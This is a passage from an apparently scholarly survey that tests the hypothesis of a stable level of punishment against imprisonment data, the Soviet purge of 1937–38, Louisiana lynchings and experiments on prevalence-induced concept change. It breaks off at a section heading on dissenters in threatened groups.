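Blumstein and colleagues next built a model that might produce the swings. They divided Canada's population into law-abiders, criminals and prisoners. Each year some law-abiders turn to crime, some criminals give it up, others go to prison, and some prisoners are released. A third of those released go straight back to crime. The researchers had to guess several of these flows and the size of the criminal population, which they put at 0.5, 1 or 1.5 per cent. The model then implied a φ₁ between 1.31 and 1.42 and a φ₂ between −0.43 and −0.50, reasonably close to the 1.23 and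 −0.43 given by the Canadian figures for 1925–1960. A simpler model, which separated only prisoners, former prisoners and people who had never been to prison, produced no swings.

The model reproduces the swings in Canada's imprisonment rate without any change in the definition of crime, which is awkward for the theory. To keep the mathematics manageable, Blumstein and colleagues held every flow at a constant rate, so the threshold for what counts as crime never moves. They conceded in a footnote that this "disregards a central element" of their theory and hoped to relax the assumption later.

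The model also has no fixed level of punishment. When the researchers raised the yearly chance that a criminal goes to prison from 1 per cent to 10 per cent, the imprisonment rate settled at 246 per 100,000 instead of 29. When they cut the average stay from five years to one, it settled at a fifth of its former level. A society that worked like this would have a stable imprisonment rate only as long as its police, courts and parole boards kept the same practices.

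### The states, and California in particular

American states write most of their own criminal law and run most of the country's prisons, so they provide many more cases. Blumstein and Moitra (1979), in *An Analysis of the Time Series of the Imprisonment Rate*, fitted a straight line to the rate in each of 47 states from 1926 to 1974. They found no significant trend in 13 states, a falling rate in 28 and a rising rate in six. They described the trends as small because the line moved by less than 1.5 prisoners per 100,000 a year in every state but Nevada.

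Over 49 years, however, small yearly changes add up. South Carolina's line rises from about 36 prisoners per 100,000 to 106, and Minnesota's falls from about 96 to 40, so the amount of punishment was hardly constant in either state. The statistical tests behind the count of 28, 13 and six are also doubtful, because they assume that one year's departure from the line is unrelated to the next year's. Blumstein and colleagues had found the opposite two years earlier.

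The national rate looked steadier partly because increases in some states offset decreases in others. The standard deviation was 11 per cent of the average for the 47 states together, but between 15 and 25 per cent for most of them individually. Even the national figure depends on the starting date. The combined state rate rose from 76 in 1926 to 120 in 1940, and the series in the 1973 article begins in 1930, after part of that rise.

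In *Test of the Stability of Punishment Hypothesis* (1981), Berk, Rauma and colleagues ran the most direct test. They borrowed models from macroeconomics that include an explicit term for a pull towards equilibrium, and applied them to California from the opening of its prison system in 1851 until 1970. They found no evidence for the hypothesis.

California was one of the 13 states in which Blumstein and Moitra had found no trend. But a rate can wander for half a century with nothing to pull it back and still finish near where it started, so the lack of a trend is weak evidence that anything is keeping the rate stable.

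Blumstein, Cohen, Moitra and Nagin defended the hypothesis, and Rauma (1981) answered them in *A Concluding Note on the Stability of Punishment*. Blumstein and his colleagues had stressed in earlier articles that officials need several years to notice a change and adapt to it, so a test for quick corrections might miss slow ones. But 120 years should be long enough to reveal even a slow correction. A defender might do better to argue that California, which went from the gold rush to being the most populous state in that time, was never the "relatively stable" society that the theory requires. But few places would be stable enough to meet that requirement.

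### Did the thresholds move?

None of these series measures conduct or the threshold, so none can show redefinition. The only direct evidence on thresholds in this research is a table of arrests in the 1973 article. Between 1960 and 1970, reported serious crime per head rose by 144 per cent. Blumstein and Cohen discussed how much of this came from better reporting and from inflation, which pushed more thefts over the $50 line, but they accepted that conduct had become worse. On their theory, society should have become more lenient about some kinds of conduct.

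The police made 31 per cent more arrests overall and 87 per cent more for property crime. They made fewer for vagrancy (down 42 per cent), gambling (38 per cent), sex offences (23 per cent) and drunkenness (14 per cent). Arrests on suspicion fell by more than half. Arrests for disorderly conduct fell only in the second half of the decade. Every offence for which arrests fell, except offences against family and children, was victimless, as the theory predicted.

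This is evidence that police tolerated more minor misconduct as serious crime increased. The pattern resembles the missing offenders in Essex during the Quaker troubles and has the same simple explanation, that busy officials let small matters go. But drunks and vagrants seldom went to state prison, so leniency towards them can have done little to hold down the imprisonment rate, which Blumstein and Cohen had set out to explain.

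Drug arrests, by contrast, rose more than eightfold in the decade. Blumstein and Cohen thought that drug use had spread faster than the law could adapt, and saw signs that the law was catching up. In 1970 Congress had reduced possession of marijuana for personal use from a felony to a misdemeanour, and in 1972 a national commission had recommended that it no longer be an offence. Their explanation was a reasonable guess at the time, but it also shows how hard the theory is to disprove, since a fall in arrests counts as adaptation and even a rise can be explained as a delay.

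The imprisonment rate fell by almost a fifth in the 1960s, from 118.6 to 96.7, while crime more than doubled. A lack of prison space cannot explain the fall, because the number of prisoners fell too and Blumstein and Cohen reported plenty of room. If society was adjusting its thresholds to keep punishment level, it adjusted them much too far.

### The rise after 1972

Blumstein and Cohen ended by forecasting that if crime fell in the 1970s, penalties would become harsher and new offences, such as ecological nuisance, might be created until punishment returned to its normal level. They doubted that the enlarged criminal justice system would "let itself become bored from inactivity". If crime kept rising, they expected pressure to decriminalise victimless offences. Neither forecast included a lasting rise in punishment.

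The US imprisonment rate began to rise in 1972 and kept rising for more than thirty years. *The Scale of Imprisonment in the United States* (Zimring, 2010) reports that it doubled by 1988 and then doubled again, reaching 502 prisoners per 100,000 in 2007. That is 44 standard deviations above the average for 1930–1970. Zimring called Blumstein and Cohen's 1973 article probably the most important on imprisonment in its journal's first century and "certainly the most ironically timed". He thought the increase destroyed their theory. He also thought they had started from a stable rate and looked for a theory to explain it, wrongly assuming that the years in their data were typical.

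Blumstein came to describe the period in a similar way. The abstract of Blumstein (1995), in *Crime and Punishment in the United States Over 20 Years*, gives an imprisonment rate of about 110 for the fifty years to 1974, followed by exponential growth to more than 350. Over those last twenty years, crime rates had fluctuated around a stable average. He and Cohen had proposed that punishment, rather than crime, stays constant, but crime had now been the steadier of the two. He now asked why so much more imprisonment had not reduced crime significantly. One explanation he considered was that the additional prisoners were mainly drug offenders, who would have added little to the crime rate if they had stayed free. He and Cohen had expected the law to adapt to drug use by becoming more tolerant, but if this explanation is right, it sent users or dealers to prison in large numbers instead.

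The rate has since fallen. *Prisoners in 2023* (Mueller and Kluckow, 2025) gives 479 per 100,000 for the end of 2013, 355 for 2022 and 360 for 2023, the latest year with a national figure. The increase in 2022 was the first in nearly a decade, according to The Sentencing Project's *Mass Incarceration Trends* (2026). For 2024, *Federal Prisoner Statistics Collected Under First Step Act, 2025* (Bureau of Justice Statistics, 2026) shows a drop of about 1 per cent in the federal count, but federal prisons hold only about an eighth of all prisoners. The imprisonment rates cover people sentenced to more than a year. *Jail Inmates in 2024* (Zeng, 2026) reports that local jails held another 194 people per 100,000 in mid-2024.

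### Can the theory survive?

Blumstein and colleagues had allowed for departures from stability during "severely disruptive periods like wars or depressions". The rise after 1972 lasted almost as long as the stable period that had inspired the theory. If a defender counts those 35 years as another disruption, no data series of ordinary length could be evidence against the theory.

The imprisonment rate fell by more than a quarter between 2007 and 2023, so it has not settled at a new stable level. Even if it had, the theory does not explain what would move the level from 110 to 500.

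Counting only prisoners might also be a mistake. Blumstein and Cohen listed mental institutions among the other forms of restraint researchers should examine, and Erikson treated commitment to a mental hospital as a sanction. In the 1950s, American state mental hospitals held more people than prisons did, and they later discharged most of them. Some of the growth in imprisonment may therefore have replaced confinement in hospitals. But in the 1960s the hospitals were already emptying while the imprisonment rate was also falling, so the total cannot have stayed constant through that decade.

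Erikson's inverted Parkinson's law fits the evidence a little better than the constancy claim, since the United States built many new prisons and filled them. Under that law, however, the empty places come first and officials then find people to put in them, whereas Zimring describes something closer to the reverse. By the mid-1980s more than nine-tenths of the states had their highest imprisonment rates of the century. Zimring would have expected crowding to restrain prosecutors and judges, but they kept sending people to prison, and the authorities put two or three prisoners into cells meant for one while they built more. Blumstein and Moitra, assuming the total was fixed, had advised anyone who wanted harsher punishment for some offenders to say which others should get less, a choice American officials never had to make.

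The boom changed who went to prison even before the law changed much. Zimring found no general trend between 1970 and 1985 towards creating more crimes or lengthening minimum and maximum sentences. Police, prosecutors and judges were using their existing discretion more harshly, and harsher sentencing laws followed. The threshold for prison therefore probably fell in practice, but this is not the redefinition Durkheim described. He expected standards to tighten as conduct improved, and reported crime showed no lasting improvement in the first twenty years of the boom. Blumstein considered whether crime would have risen if the country had not imprisoned so many people. Even if so, officials would have been responding to a threat of more crime, not looking for new offenders because the old ones had become scarce.

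## The Soviet purge and lynching in Louisiana

The American imprisonment rate took 35 years to more than quadruple. Punishment in the Soviet Union grew much faster. *Victims of the Soviet Penal System in the Pre-War Years* (Getty, Rittersporn and Zemskov, 1993) published figures from the newly opened police archives. The figures imply that the political police obtained about 100,000 convictions a year from 1921 to 1936, and about 672,000 a year in 1937 and 1938.

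The American sociologist Walter Connor wrote *The Manufacture of Deviance* (1972) without these figures. He treated the Stalinist purge of 1936–1938 as a modern counterpart to the witch-hunts and used it to test Erikson's claims about the limits of such campaigns. He concluded that, under certain conditions, a society can increase the amount of deviance it recognises "radically and swiftly".

### How officials filled a quota

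In 1937 Stalin was expecting war and wanted to remove anyone who might help an invader. *The Great Terror* (Jansen and Petrov 2002) describes how he did this. On 2 July the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, told regional chiefs to register all criminals and former kulaks who had returned home from camps or exile. Kulaks were peasants whom the state had dispossessed for being too prosperous. The chiefs had five days to report how many to shoot and how many to lock up. Nikita Khrushchev, who then ran the party in Moscow, reported 41,305 people in his province. Nikolai Ezhov, who headed the NKVD (the ministry that controlled the political police), adjusted the reported numbers and made them quotas in his Order No. 00447. Panels of three officials, called troikas, passed the sentences.

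| Sentence under Order No. 00447 | Quota, July 1937 | Total by November 1938 |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 75,950 | 443,220 |
| Camp or prison | 193,000 | 388,672 |
| Both | 268,950 | 831,892 |

The totals come from recent research reported in The Dmitriev Affair's *The Great Terror, 1937-1938*. An earlier count gave 767,000 people, of whom the police shot 387,000. By either count, officials far exceeded the original quotas. The operation lasted sixteen months instead of the four Ezhov had planned. He even set a quota for people already in custody. The Dmitriev Affair's *Yezhov’s initial quotas for 1st and 2nd category arrests, July 1937* lists 10,000 executions in the NKVD's labour camps.

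Officials treated these quotas as a minimum, although the Russian word for them, *limity*, suggests a ceiling. Regional chiefs could apply for more, and Ezhov told one of them "better too far than not far enough". According to VoxEU's *The dictator’s approach to electoral patterns*, superiors judged the chiefs on fulfilling their limits, just as they judged factory managers on fulfilling the economic plan. The police had also arrested several regional NKVD chiefs that July, which gave the rest a reason to be zealous. One chief later testified that his colleagues tried to outdo each other with enormous numbers, though he was under investigation himself at the time. Western Siberia had a quota of 17,000, including 5,000 executions. By early October the police there had arrested more than 25,000 people, and the troika had sentenced almost 14,000 to death. Notes to Bukovsky Archive's *31 January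 1938* (2017) mention later requests for increases from the Gorky region, Belorussia, Ukraine and Omsk.

The police began with people who already had a record, then used those prisoners to find more suspects. Ezhov ordered investigators to uncover all of a prisoner's "criminal connections", and he allowed some officers to use "physical methods" of interrogation. Goldman (2015), in *The Social Origins of Terror and Repression in the Soviet Union*, describes how each wave of arrests produced new confessions, which made the leadership more suspicious. Colleagues and neighbours also denounced more people.

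This process can grow without any change in how people behave. Suppose each arrest leads, on average, to *r* further arrests. After *n* rounds, the latest wave of arrests is *r*ⁿ times the size of the first. After ten rounds, that wave is about 58 times as large as the first if *r* is 1.5, and about a third as large if *r* is 0.9. Torture raises *r* because a prisoner in pain will name almost anyone, while a court that insists on evidence lowers it. A quota can keep the arrests going even when *r* is below 1, since officials who run short of names have to look for more.

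### The conditions for expansion

Connor thought the most important condition was a special, repressive type of control system. The archives show how much the Soviet system had changed. The authorities convicted 20.8 per cent of the people the security police arrested in the 1920s, 61.7 per cent in 1930–1936 and 85.4 per cent in 1937–1938. In August 1937 the state's chief prosecutor, Andrei Vyshinskii, told his regional subordinates that they did not need to follow legal procedure or approve arrests in advance.

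Connor's other condition was a way of dealing with deviants that at least appeared to keep down the cost of isolating them. The Politburo gave the NKVD 75 million rubles for Order No. 00447, a third of it for rail fares to the camps, and planned to put the prisoners to work on construction sites and in forests. Connor was wise to write "appears", because officials could act on the hope that the camps would pay for themselves whether or not they ever did. Executions cost even less, and officials shot more than half of the people they sentenced under the order.

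Erikson's argument from capacity fails here. Getty and colleagues report that in early 1938 Soviet prisons held 548,756 people in space meant for 155,439. A government that tolerates crowding and does not intend to keep many of its prisoners alive can punish far more people than its prisons were built to hold.

Counting convictions of every kind, as a defender of the constancy claim might, removes the peak in 1937–1938 but does not produce a constant total. In those two years 1.34 million people were convicted in political police cases, and the courts prosecuted about 1.57 million for offences they did not class as counter-revolutionary. Together that makes at most about 1.5 million people a year. The Russian republic alone convicted more than 2 million people in 1933, most of whom were not imprisoned. Its total had fallen to 1.2 million by 1935, too early for the political cases of 1937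 to have displaced ordinary ones from the courts. Severe punishment did rise sharply during the terror. The police executed 681,692 people in 1937–1938, about 85 per cent of all the executions in political police cases that Getty and colleagues could document between 1921 and 1953.

Erikson could also reply that his claim assumes a steady effort at control, which Stalin did not maintain. But then the number of deviants would stay constant only as long as nobody in power wanted more of them.

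The purge does support Erikson's view that it is hard to stop being a deviant. The constitution of 1936 had restored the exiled kulaks' rights, but Ezhov and Vyshinskii recommended that the kulaks remain in their places of exile. In April 1937 Ezhov told Stalin that the camps and prisons released more than 60,000 people a month and that the NKVD found work for at most 7,000 of them. He wrote that the rest could not find regular jobs and went back to crime. He proposed finding jobs for more of them and holding prisoners who had not reformed for up to three extra years. By August the state was shooting people from the same group.

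### Punishment without an audience

The purge gives much less support to the boundary claim. Moscow held public trials of former party leaders, which could have shown people what the regime would no longer tolerate. But the NKVD kept the mass operations secret. Jansen and Petrov quote Sergei Mironov, its chief in Western Siberia, telling his officers to find a place to bury the bodies and, if it was in a wood, to cut away the turf first so that they could lay it back over the grave. Neighbours would notice that someone had vanished, but they could not learn from this what he had done wrong.

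Often the person punished had done nothing wrong. Ezhov told his regional chiefs that the operation would inevitably destroy some innocent people, and that an extra thousand deaths were no great matter. Gregory, Schröder and Sonin (2011), in *Rational dictators and the killing of innocents*, argue that when a dictator has poor information about who his enemies are, it can be rational for him to kill and imprison people he knows may be harmless. If he fears one surviving enemy more than he values many loyal citizens, he will punish on very slight suspicion. This explains the secrecy and size of the purge without referring to boundaries, but it does not explain why Stalin believed he had so many enemies. Erikson's idea of a society unsure of itself may still help explain that.

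### Lynching as a measure of crisis

Louisiana offered a different kind of test, because the punishments there were public and one crisis affected many communities at once. Inverarity (1976), in *Populism and Lynching in Louisiana, 1889-1896*, took his evidence of the crisis from election results rather than from the wave of punishment itself. He measured punishment by lynchings, in which white crowds killed people, usually Black men, whom they accused of crimes. He thought lynchings were closer than trials run by magistrates to Durkheim's idea of a ritual punishment that involves the whole society. Few of the killers hid their faces, and newspapers sometimes printed their photographs.

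The crisis was a split among white Southerners. After the Civil War, Congress remade the governments of the Southern states and gave Black men the vote. White people of all classes then united behind the Democratic Party. In the 1890s the Populist Party, made up of small farmers and labourers, broke this unity. The Populists appealed to Black voters. They wanted cheaper credit, higher wages and regulated railways, all of which the planters and merchants opposed. In 1896 the Populists and their allies won 40 per cent of the seats in Louisiana's legislature.

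The timing of the lynchings fits the theory fairly well. Louisiana averaged 17 incidents in the election years of 1892, 1894 and 1896. Inverarity's averages imply about seven a year in 1893 and 1895, and he reports five a year from 1897 to 1918. The contrast with the years before the Populists is less certain. His totals imply between six and ten incidents a year in 1889–1891, depending on whether his averages include the 12 lynchings that he could not place in a parish, Louisiana's equivalent of a county.

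Inverarity then compared the 59 parishes, which had 83 incidents in total. Durkheim had distinguished the *mechanical* solidarity of people who resemble one another from the *organic* solidarity of people who depend on one another's different work, and he associated harsh collective punishment with the mechanical kind. Inverarity could not observe mechanical solidarity directly, so he built a statistical model of its supposed causes and effects. He assumed that three conditions produced it: a large Black population, which would frighten white people into unity; a lack of towns; and a white population of one religion. He expected solidarity to raise both the Democratic vote and the number of lynchings.

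By this measure, parishes with more solidarity had moderately more lynchings. Inverarity concluded that a boundary crisis leads to a wave of punishment only in communities that have solidarity in Durkheim's first sense. The model only just fitted the data, with a chi-square of 11.61 and six degrees of freedom. If the model were true, chance would produce a fit at least that bad about 7 per cent of the time. Towns had a small effect, in the opposite direction to the one Inverarity predicted. When he allowed the number of Black residents to affect lynchings directly, the estimated effect of solidarity fell by more than half.

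### The objections of 1977

Richard Bagozzi, Ira Wasserman, and Whitney Pope with Charles Ragin replied in the same journal the following year. Between them, they questioned Inverarity's measure of solidarity and his statistics, and criticized him for neglecting political and economic conflict. His own tables and footnotes show that these objections are serious.

The measure of solidarity is the weakest part of Inverarity's study. Black voters generally preferred the Republicans, but planters and party officials could coerce them or falsify the count. In the 1896 election for governor, the Democratic share was much higher in parishes with more Black residents (a correlation of about 0.65). In that year's presidential election, which contemporaries considered fair, the correlation was −0.10. The two elections are not quite comparable, because the Populists backed the Democratic candidate for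 president, but Inverarity acknowledged that these votes reflected the parties' capacity for fraud. A high score on his scale may show that a few powerful men controlled a parish rather than that its white residents agreed.

The same vote also makes the theory hard to refute. Where the Democrats did badly, the Populists had usually done well, so white people were probably most divided there. If lynchings had been most common in those parishes, Inverarity could have said that the crisis caused them. But lynchings were somewhat more common where the Democrats did well, and he attributed them to solidarity. He needed separate measures of how united a parish had been beforehand and how badly the Populists had divided it.

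The number of Black residents has a correlation of 0.42 with lynchings, while none of the five indicators of solidarity has a correlation above 0.30. The model also centres on an unmeasured quantity that Inverarity calls solidarity, and it could fit the data even if the quantity is something else. He admitted that someone else might call the quantity frustration.

He considered whether the lynchings were political violence. Mobs accused 79 per cent of their victims of murder or rape in election years, compared with 46 per cent in other years, which he took as evidence against a political motive. He added that open political murders were so common that nobody needed to invent a crime as cover. But killing any Black man shortly before an election, even one with no role in politics, might have frightened his neighbours out of voting, whatever the mob accused him of.

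### Lynching and elections elsewhere

Later researchers have disagreed about whether Populism led to lynching. Chamberlain and Yanus (2022) review the conflicting results in *The Southern Farmers’ Alliance, Populists, and lynching* and compare North and South Carolina between 1888 and 1895. They counted local branches of the Farmers' Alliance, the organisation of white farmers from which the Populist Party grew. In South Carolina, counties with a lynching averaged 36 branches and other counties averaged 23. In North Carolina the averages were 20 and 15, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

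This fits poorly with the idea that a split among white people leads to lynching. North Carolina had the South's most successful Populist Party, which won the legislature with the Republicans in 1894, yet Chamberlain and Yanus counted only 13 lynchings there, in 96 counties. They counted 28 in 35 counties in South Carolina, where the Democrats, led by the white supremacist Ben Tillman, absorbed the Alliance before a strong third party could form. Inverarity's amended version fits better because it predicts more lynching where white people remain united. But the South Carolina result disappears when Chamberlain and Yanus measure branches per farm instead of the number of branches, so it is not strong support for that version.

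Across the wider South, lynchings became more likely as congressional elections approached, until the states took the vote from Black citizens by law. After that, the timing of elections made no difference. In *The Influence of Political Dynamics on Southern Lynch Mob Formation and Lethality*, Hagen, Makovi and Bearman added attempted lynchings from three states that someone, usually the police, had stopped. They found that mobs were more likely to kill where the Republican vote was low. Earlier studies had counted only the mobs that succeeded, so they missed an effect of politics on whether anyone stopped them.

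### A community's limits or a faction's rivals?

Neither case shows a constant amount of deviance. Soviet executions rose and fell with orders from Moscow, and lynchings in Louisiana fell by more than half in the years between elections. But Inverarity had no figures for the ordinary courts, so the total number of people punished in Louisiana might have been steadier than the number lynched.

In both places the punishers believed that their order was under threat, but the public's part in the punishment differed. Stalin and his police ran the mass operations, and the public had no say in the quotas. The best explanation is that Stalin was destroying possible rivals and their possible supporters. In Louisiana, large crowds took part by choice. In *Penal Excess and Surplus Meaning*, Garland treats the most public lynchings as a kind of informal criminal punishment, shaped by white supremacy,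 and describes a strict racial code that competed with state law and usually prevailed. On this evidence, white Southerners were defending a shared limit. Mobs accused a tenth of their Black victims of offences against racial etiquette, such as disobedience.

But the community that shared this limit did not include everyone who lived there. In the average Louisiana parish, slightly more than half the residents were Black. If the community means all residents, one part of it was terrorising the other, and some of its leaders had a great deal to gain. The sociologist Stewart Tolnay told UGA Research Magazine that he blamed local politicians most, because so many used racism as a political tool. The Democrats ended the Populist threat by adopting some of the Populists' programme and disenfranchising Black citizens. Louisiana had 130,334 registered Black voters in 1896 and 1,342 in 1904.

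A faction can therefore use a boundary that its followers sincerely believe in. A researcher could test which motive mattered more by comparing places where white people were equally divided but Black votes could decide the result in only some. If mobs were marking a boundary, lynching should have risen about equally in all of these places. If Democrats were suppressing opponents, it should have risen mainly where Black votes could decide the result.

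## Experiments on judging rare faults and on groups under threat

In Louisiana and the Soviet Union, people's conduct, their fears and their leaders' interests all changed together, so it is hard to say what drove the punishment. Experimenters can change one of these and hold the others constant. They have tested the redefinition claim by making bad cases rarer while people were judging them, and the boundary claim by threatening small groups and watching how the members treated a dissenter.

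### An ethics board that saw fewer bad proposals

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reported seven studies in which people judged whether items belonged to a category while its members became rarer or more common. In the study most like Durkheim's society of saints, 84 Harvard students acted as reviewers on a university ethics board. They read 240 short proposals for experiments on paid volunteers and decided whether to approve or reject each one.

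To measure how bad the proposals were without relying on the students' judgments, the researchers had about 360 Americans rate them online from 1 (definitely do not allow) to 7 (definitely allow). They called a proposal ethical if its average rating was above 6, ambiguous if it was above 4 and no higher than 6, and unethical if it was 4 or lower. In one ethical proposal, volunteers would list the cities they most wanted to visit. In an ambiguous one, researchers would hand volunteers a plant, tell them it relieved itching, and record their reaction when it made them itch. In an unethical one, volunteers would lick a frozen piece of human faeces.

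Half of the students saw the three kinds of proposal about equally often throughout. For the other half, the share of unethical proposals fell in steps from a third to 4 per cent. The first group judged ambiguous proposals the same way at the end as at the start, while the second group rejected more of them at the end. The effect is statistically clear (coefficient 5.10, 95 per cent confidence interval 3.09 to 7.10). But the coefficient comes from a log-odds model that combines the student's group, the trial number and the proposal's rating, so it does not translate directly into a number of extra rejections.

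The raters' scores show that the cases improved while the students' standards tightened, which is the kind of evidence needed to support the redefinition claim. In their abstract, Levari and colleagues call the newly rejected requests "innocuous", which is too strong, because these were doubtful cases, such as the one involving a plant that makes people itch.

The study also differs from a monastery in an important way, because the students were judging other people's proposals and were unaffected by rejecting them. A monk who wants a stricter rule has to live under it himself, which might make him more cautious.

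The result does not support constancy either. Suppose students reject every unethical proposal, none of the ethical ones and 30 per cent of the ambiguous ones. If the three kinds are equally common, they reject 43 per cent of all proposals. If only 4 per cent are unethical and the other two kinds share the rest equally, the students must reject 82 per cent of the ambiguous ones to keep the total at 43 per cent. Levari and colleagues did not test whether the total held steady, and a much smaller rise in rejections of ambiguous proposals would produce their result.

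### Warnings, prizes and feedback

In five of the other studies, people decided whether dots ranging in color from purple to blue were blue. In the sixth, they decided whether computer-generated faces were threatening.

| Participants | What they judged | What the researchers changed | What happened to the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | Dots | Blue dots fell from 50% to 6% | Widened |
| 39 | Dots | The same, with a warning that blue dots would become less common | Widened |
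| 91 | Dots | The same, with some told to be consistent and some of those also offered a prize | Widened in every version |
| 37 | Dots | Some saw a gradual fall, others a sudden one | Widened about equally |
| 22 | Dots | Blue dots rose from 6% to 50% | Narrowed |
| 48 | Faces | Threatening faces fell from 50% to 6% | Widened |
| 84 | Proposals | Unethical proposals fell from 33% to 4% | Widened |

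Telling people to be consistent did not stop the effect, and offering them money as well weakened it but did not eliminate it. The coefficient comparing people who saw blue dots become rarer with those who saw a steady mix was 22.0 without a warning or prize, 27.8 when people were told to be consistent, and 15.3 when they could also win money. The prize was only $10 for each of the five most consistent participants, and a judge with a reputation to protect has a stronger incentive. None of these studies tested a warning or a prize on the ethics task, so they do not show that people are unable to hold a moral standard steady when they try.

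Feedback can reverse the effect. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dots task online and analysed the answers of 51 people. Each person did the task once without feedback and once with feedback after every dot. "Blue" counted as right if the dot came from the bluer half of the scale. When blue dots fell from 50 to 10 per cent, people without feedback called more of the doubtful dots blue, as before. With feedback, they called fewer dots blue and even missed some obvious ones. Airport screeners and radiologists are also more likely to miss weapons or tumours when these are rare.

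A second experiment, in which 48 people sorted rounded and bumpy shapes, produced the same reversal. But people who had started with feedback did not widen the category when the feedback stopped.

An abbot in a community of saints has no correct answers to check his judgments against. If he punishes a cough, nobody immediately tells him he was mistaken, so his situation is closer to that of people who get no feedback. Appeals and public protest give courts some correction, but it comes late and shows only what other people think. Lyu and colleagues note that nobody knows how delayed or patchy feedback would affect the result. If it works like immediate feedback, a court that answers to a higher one should resist redefining deviance better than an isolated monastery.

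### Replications and failures

*The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, a 2025 conference abstract, reports two more experiments that replicated the colour result. In a further test, people judged only how similar colours looked, and their answers also changed with the mix of colours shown. This suggests that the effect is more than a habit of pressing one key.

The ethics result has had less scrutiny. Devine, Neumann and colleagues (2020), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults*, gave the dots and ethics tasks to 60 people with an average age of 22 and 60 with an average age of 70. The older group's standards shifted less in both tasks. Levari was one of the researchers, so this was not an independent check. FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change*, a page nominating the original paper for replication, still included a call for collaborators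 in August 2026.

The effect does not appear everywhere. Lyu and colleagues cite a study of fingerprint matching that found no shift in either direction without feedback. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Albrecht and Spektor doubt that the effect is a universal feature of thought, because it appeared in judgements of women's bodies but not men's. This example is weaker than it sounds, because the study of young men did find a shift when the frequency of muscular bodies changed, though not when the frequency of thin ones did. Albrecht and Spektor also cite studies of emotion in which adults and children shifted their categories considerably once feedback stopped. Those results are hard to reconcile with the shapes experiment, in which earlier feedback seemed to protect people from the shift.

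### Why the standard moves

Lyu and colleagues suggest that people keep a rough count of how often they say yes. When the count drops, they suspect they have become too strict about what counts as blue, and they correct for it. This is like Erikson's quota, but for one person. The correction happens only while people misjudge how common the thing is. This explanation does not easily show why a plain warning failed, though people who know that blue dots are getting rarer may still underestimate the drop.

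Another explanation, which Devine and colleagues take from a model by Robert Wilson, is that each judgement depends on the ones just before it. The chance of calling item *t* blue or unethical is

*p*ₜ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁*f*ₜ + β₂*F*ₜ + β₃*C*ₜ))).

Here *f*ₜ is the current item, *F*ₜ is a fading memory of recent items, *C*ₜ is a fading memory of recent answers, and the βs are weights. People judge each item by contrast with recent ones, so a doubtful proposal looks worse after a run of harmless ones. They also tend to repeat their recent answers, which works against this effect. Older adults repeated their answers more, which may be why their standards moved less. Both influences operate even when the mix of items is steady, so explaining the shift requires no special mechanism for when wrongdoing becomes rare. Because these memories fade, the shift might also be short-lived, whereas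 a change in morals has to last beyond the last few cases.

Range–frequency theory is the most useful of these explanations for thinking about Durkheim. According to the theory, people judge an item by combining its position between the two extremes they have seen with its rank among all the items. In a simple example, acts are spread evenly over a scale of seriousness from 0 to 10, position and rank count equally, and people condemn any act that scores above 0.5. A fault rated 4 is 40 per cent of the way up the scale and worse than 40 per cent of acts, so it scores 0.4 and people let it pass. If acts rated above 5 then shrink to 6 per cent of the total, the same fault is worse than about 75 per cent of acts. Its score rises to 0.58, and people condemn it.

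If the few remaining grave acts are much worse than before, running up to 20, the fault is only 20 per cent of the way up the scale. Its score drops to 0.48, and it passes again. Albrecht and Spektor report that Levari tested this in 2022 and found that stretching the scale reduced or removed the effect.

In a monastery where acts above 5 never happen, a fault of 5 is the worst act anyone sees, so it gets the top score of 1, as the gravest crime did before. This gives a reason, which Durkheim's own argument lacked, for small faults to cause *the same* scandal as crimes and not just more than they used to. But it works only if the saints compare their faults with one another's and ignore the world outside. Columbanus still had that world in mind, since he set penances for laymen too. The score is also only relative, so a judge may think a fault the worst he has ever seen and still believe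 it deserves very little punishment.

Albrecht and Spektor also trained a small neural network with a short memory on items whose mix changed partway through. It shifted in the opposite direction from people and missed 39 per cent of the rare items. They conclude that learning from a sequence is not enough to produce the human effect. But they trained the network on correct labels, so it is more like Lyu's participants who received feedback, and those participants shifted in the same direction as the network.

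### Rarity and reputation

People might also have a good reason to judge a rare fault more harshly. In *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006) and *Laws and Norms* (2011), the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole modelled people who care what others infer about their character. In the simplest version, everyone whose character falls below some cut-off commits the fault. Onlookers cannot see character, so they judge each person by the average character of everyone who made the same choice.

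If character follows a standard normal curve with the cut-off at *z*, the gap between the two averages is

φ(*z*)/(1 − Φ(*z*)) + φ(*z*)/Φ(*z*),

where φ is the height of the curve and Φ the share of people below the cut-off. The first term is how far those who avoid the fault stand above the general average, and the second is how far those who commit it fall below.

| Share who commit the fault | Average of those who avoid it | Average of those who commit it | Gap, in standard deviations |
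|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | −0.80 | 1.60 |
| 16% | 0.29 | −1.53 | 1.81 |
| 2.3% | 0.06 | −2.37 | 2.43 |

Onlookers learn fairly little about a person from a fault that half the population commits. If only one person in 44 commits it, they can infer that he is far from ordinary and reasonably trust him less. The extra stigma may then deter some of the remaining offenders, which makes the fault rarer still. Durkheim also thought that people respect a rule more when nobody breaks it, but in this model the rule's added force comes from concern for reputation.

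The rise depends on the shape of the curve. If character is spread evenly over a range, the gap is always half the width of that range, however rare the fault. Character has no natural unit, so nobody can directly measure which shape is right.

Even with the normal curve, the gap grows by only half as the fault becomes 22 times rarer. If the blame each offender receives is proportional to the gap, total blame is far from constant, falling by more than nine-tenths, from 0.80 per head to 0.06.

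How bad the remaining offenders are also depends on why the fault became rare. Suppose it falls from 16 to 2.3 per cent because the police have become more effective, while character stays the same. Only the worst still commit it, and their average drops from −1.53 to −2.37. If instead everyone's character improves by one standard deviation and the cut-off stays at −1, the fault becomes just as rare, but the offenders' average on the old scale is −1.37, slightly better than the original −1.53. They look worse because their neighbours have improved. People in a community of saints could therefore despise an offender who would seem like an average sinner anywhere else.

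The reputation model cannot explain the ethics study, whose participants judged proposals without learning anything about who had written them. The model also describes harsher judgement of one fixed fault, while redefinition requires people to start condemning lesser faults. It might be extended to cover those. When nearly everyone avoids theft, avoiding it earns a person almost no credit (0.06 in the last row), so anyone who wants to be thought unusually good has to keep a stricter rule. That seems plausible for monks who compete in fasting, but it predicts more admiration for the strict at least as strongly as it predicts more punishment for the lax.

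### A dissenter in a threatened group

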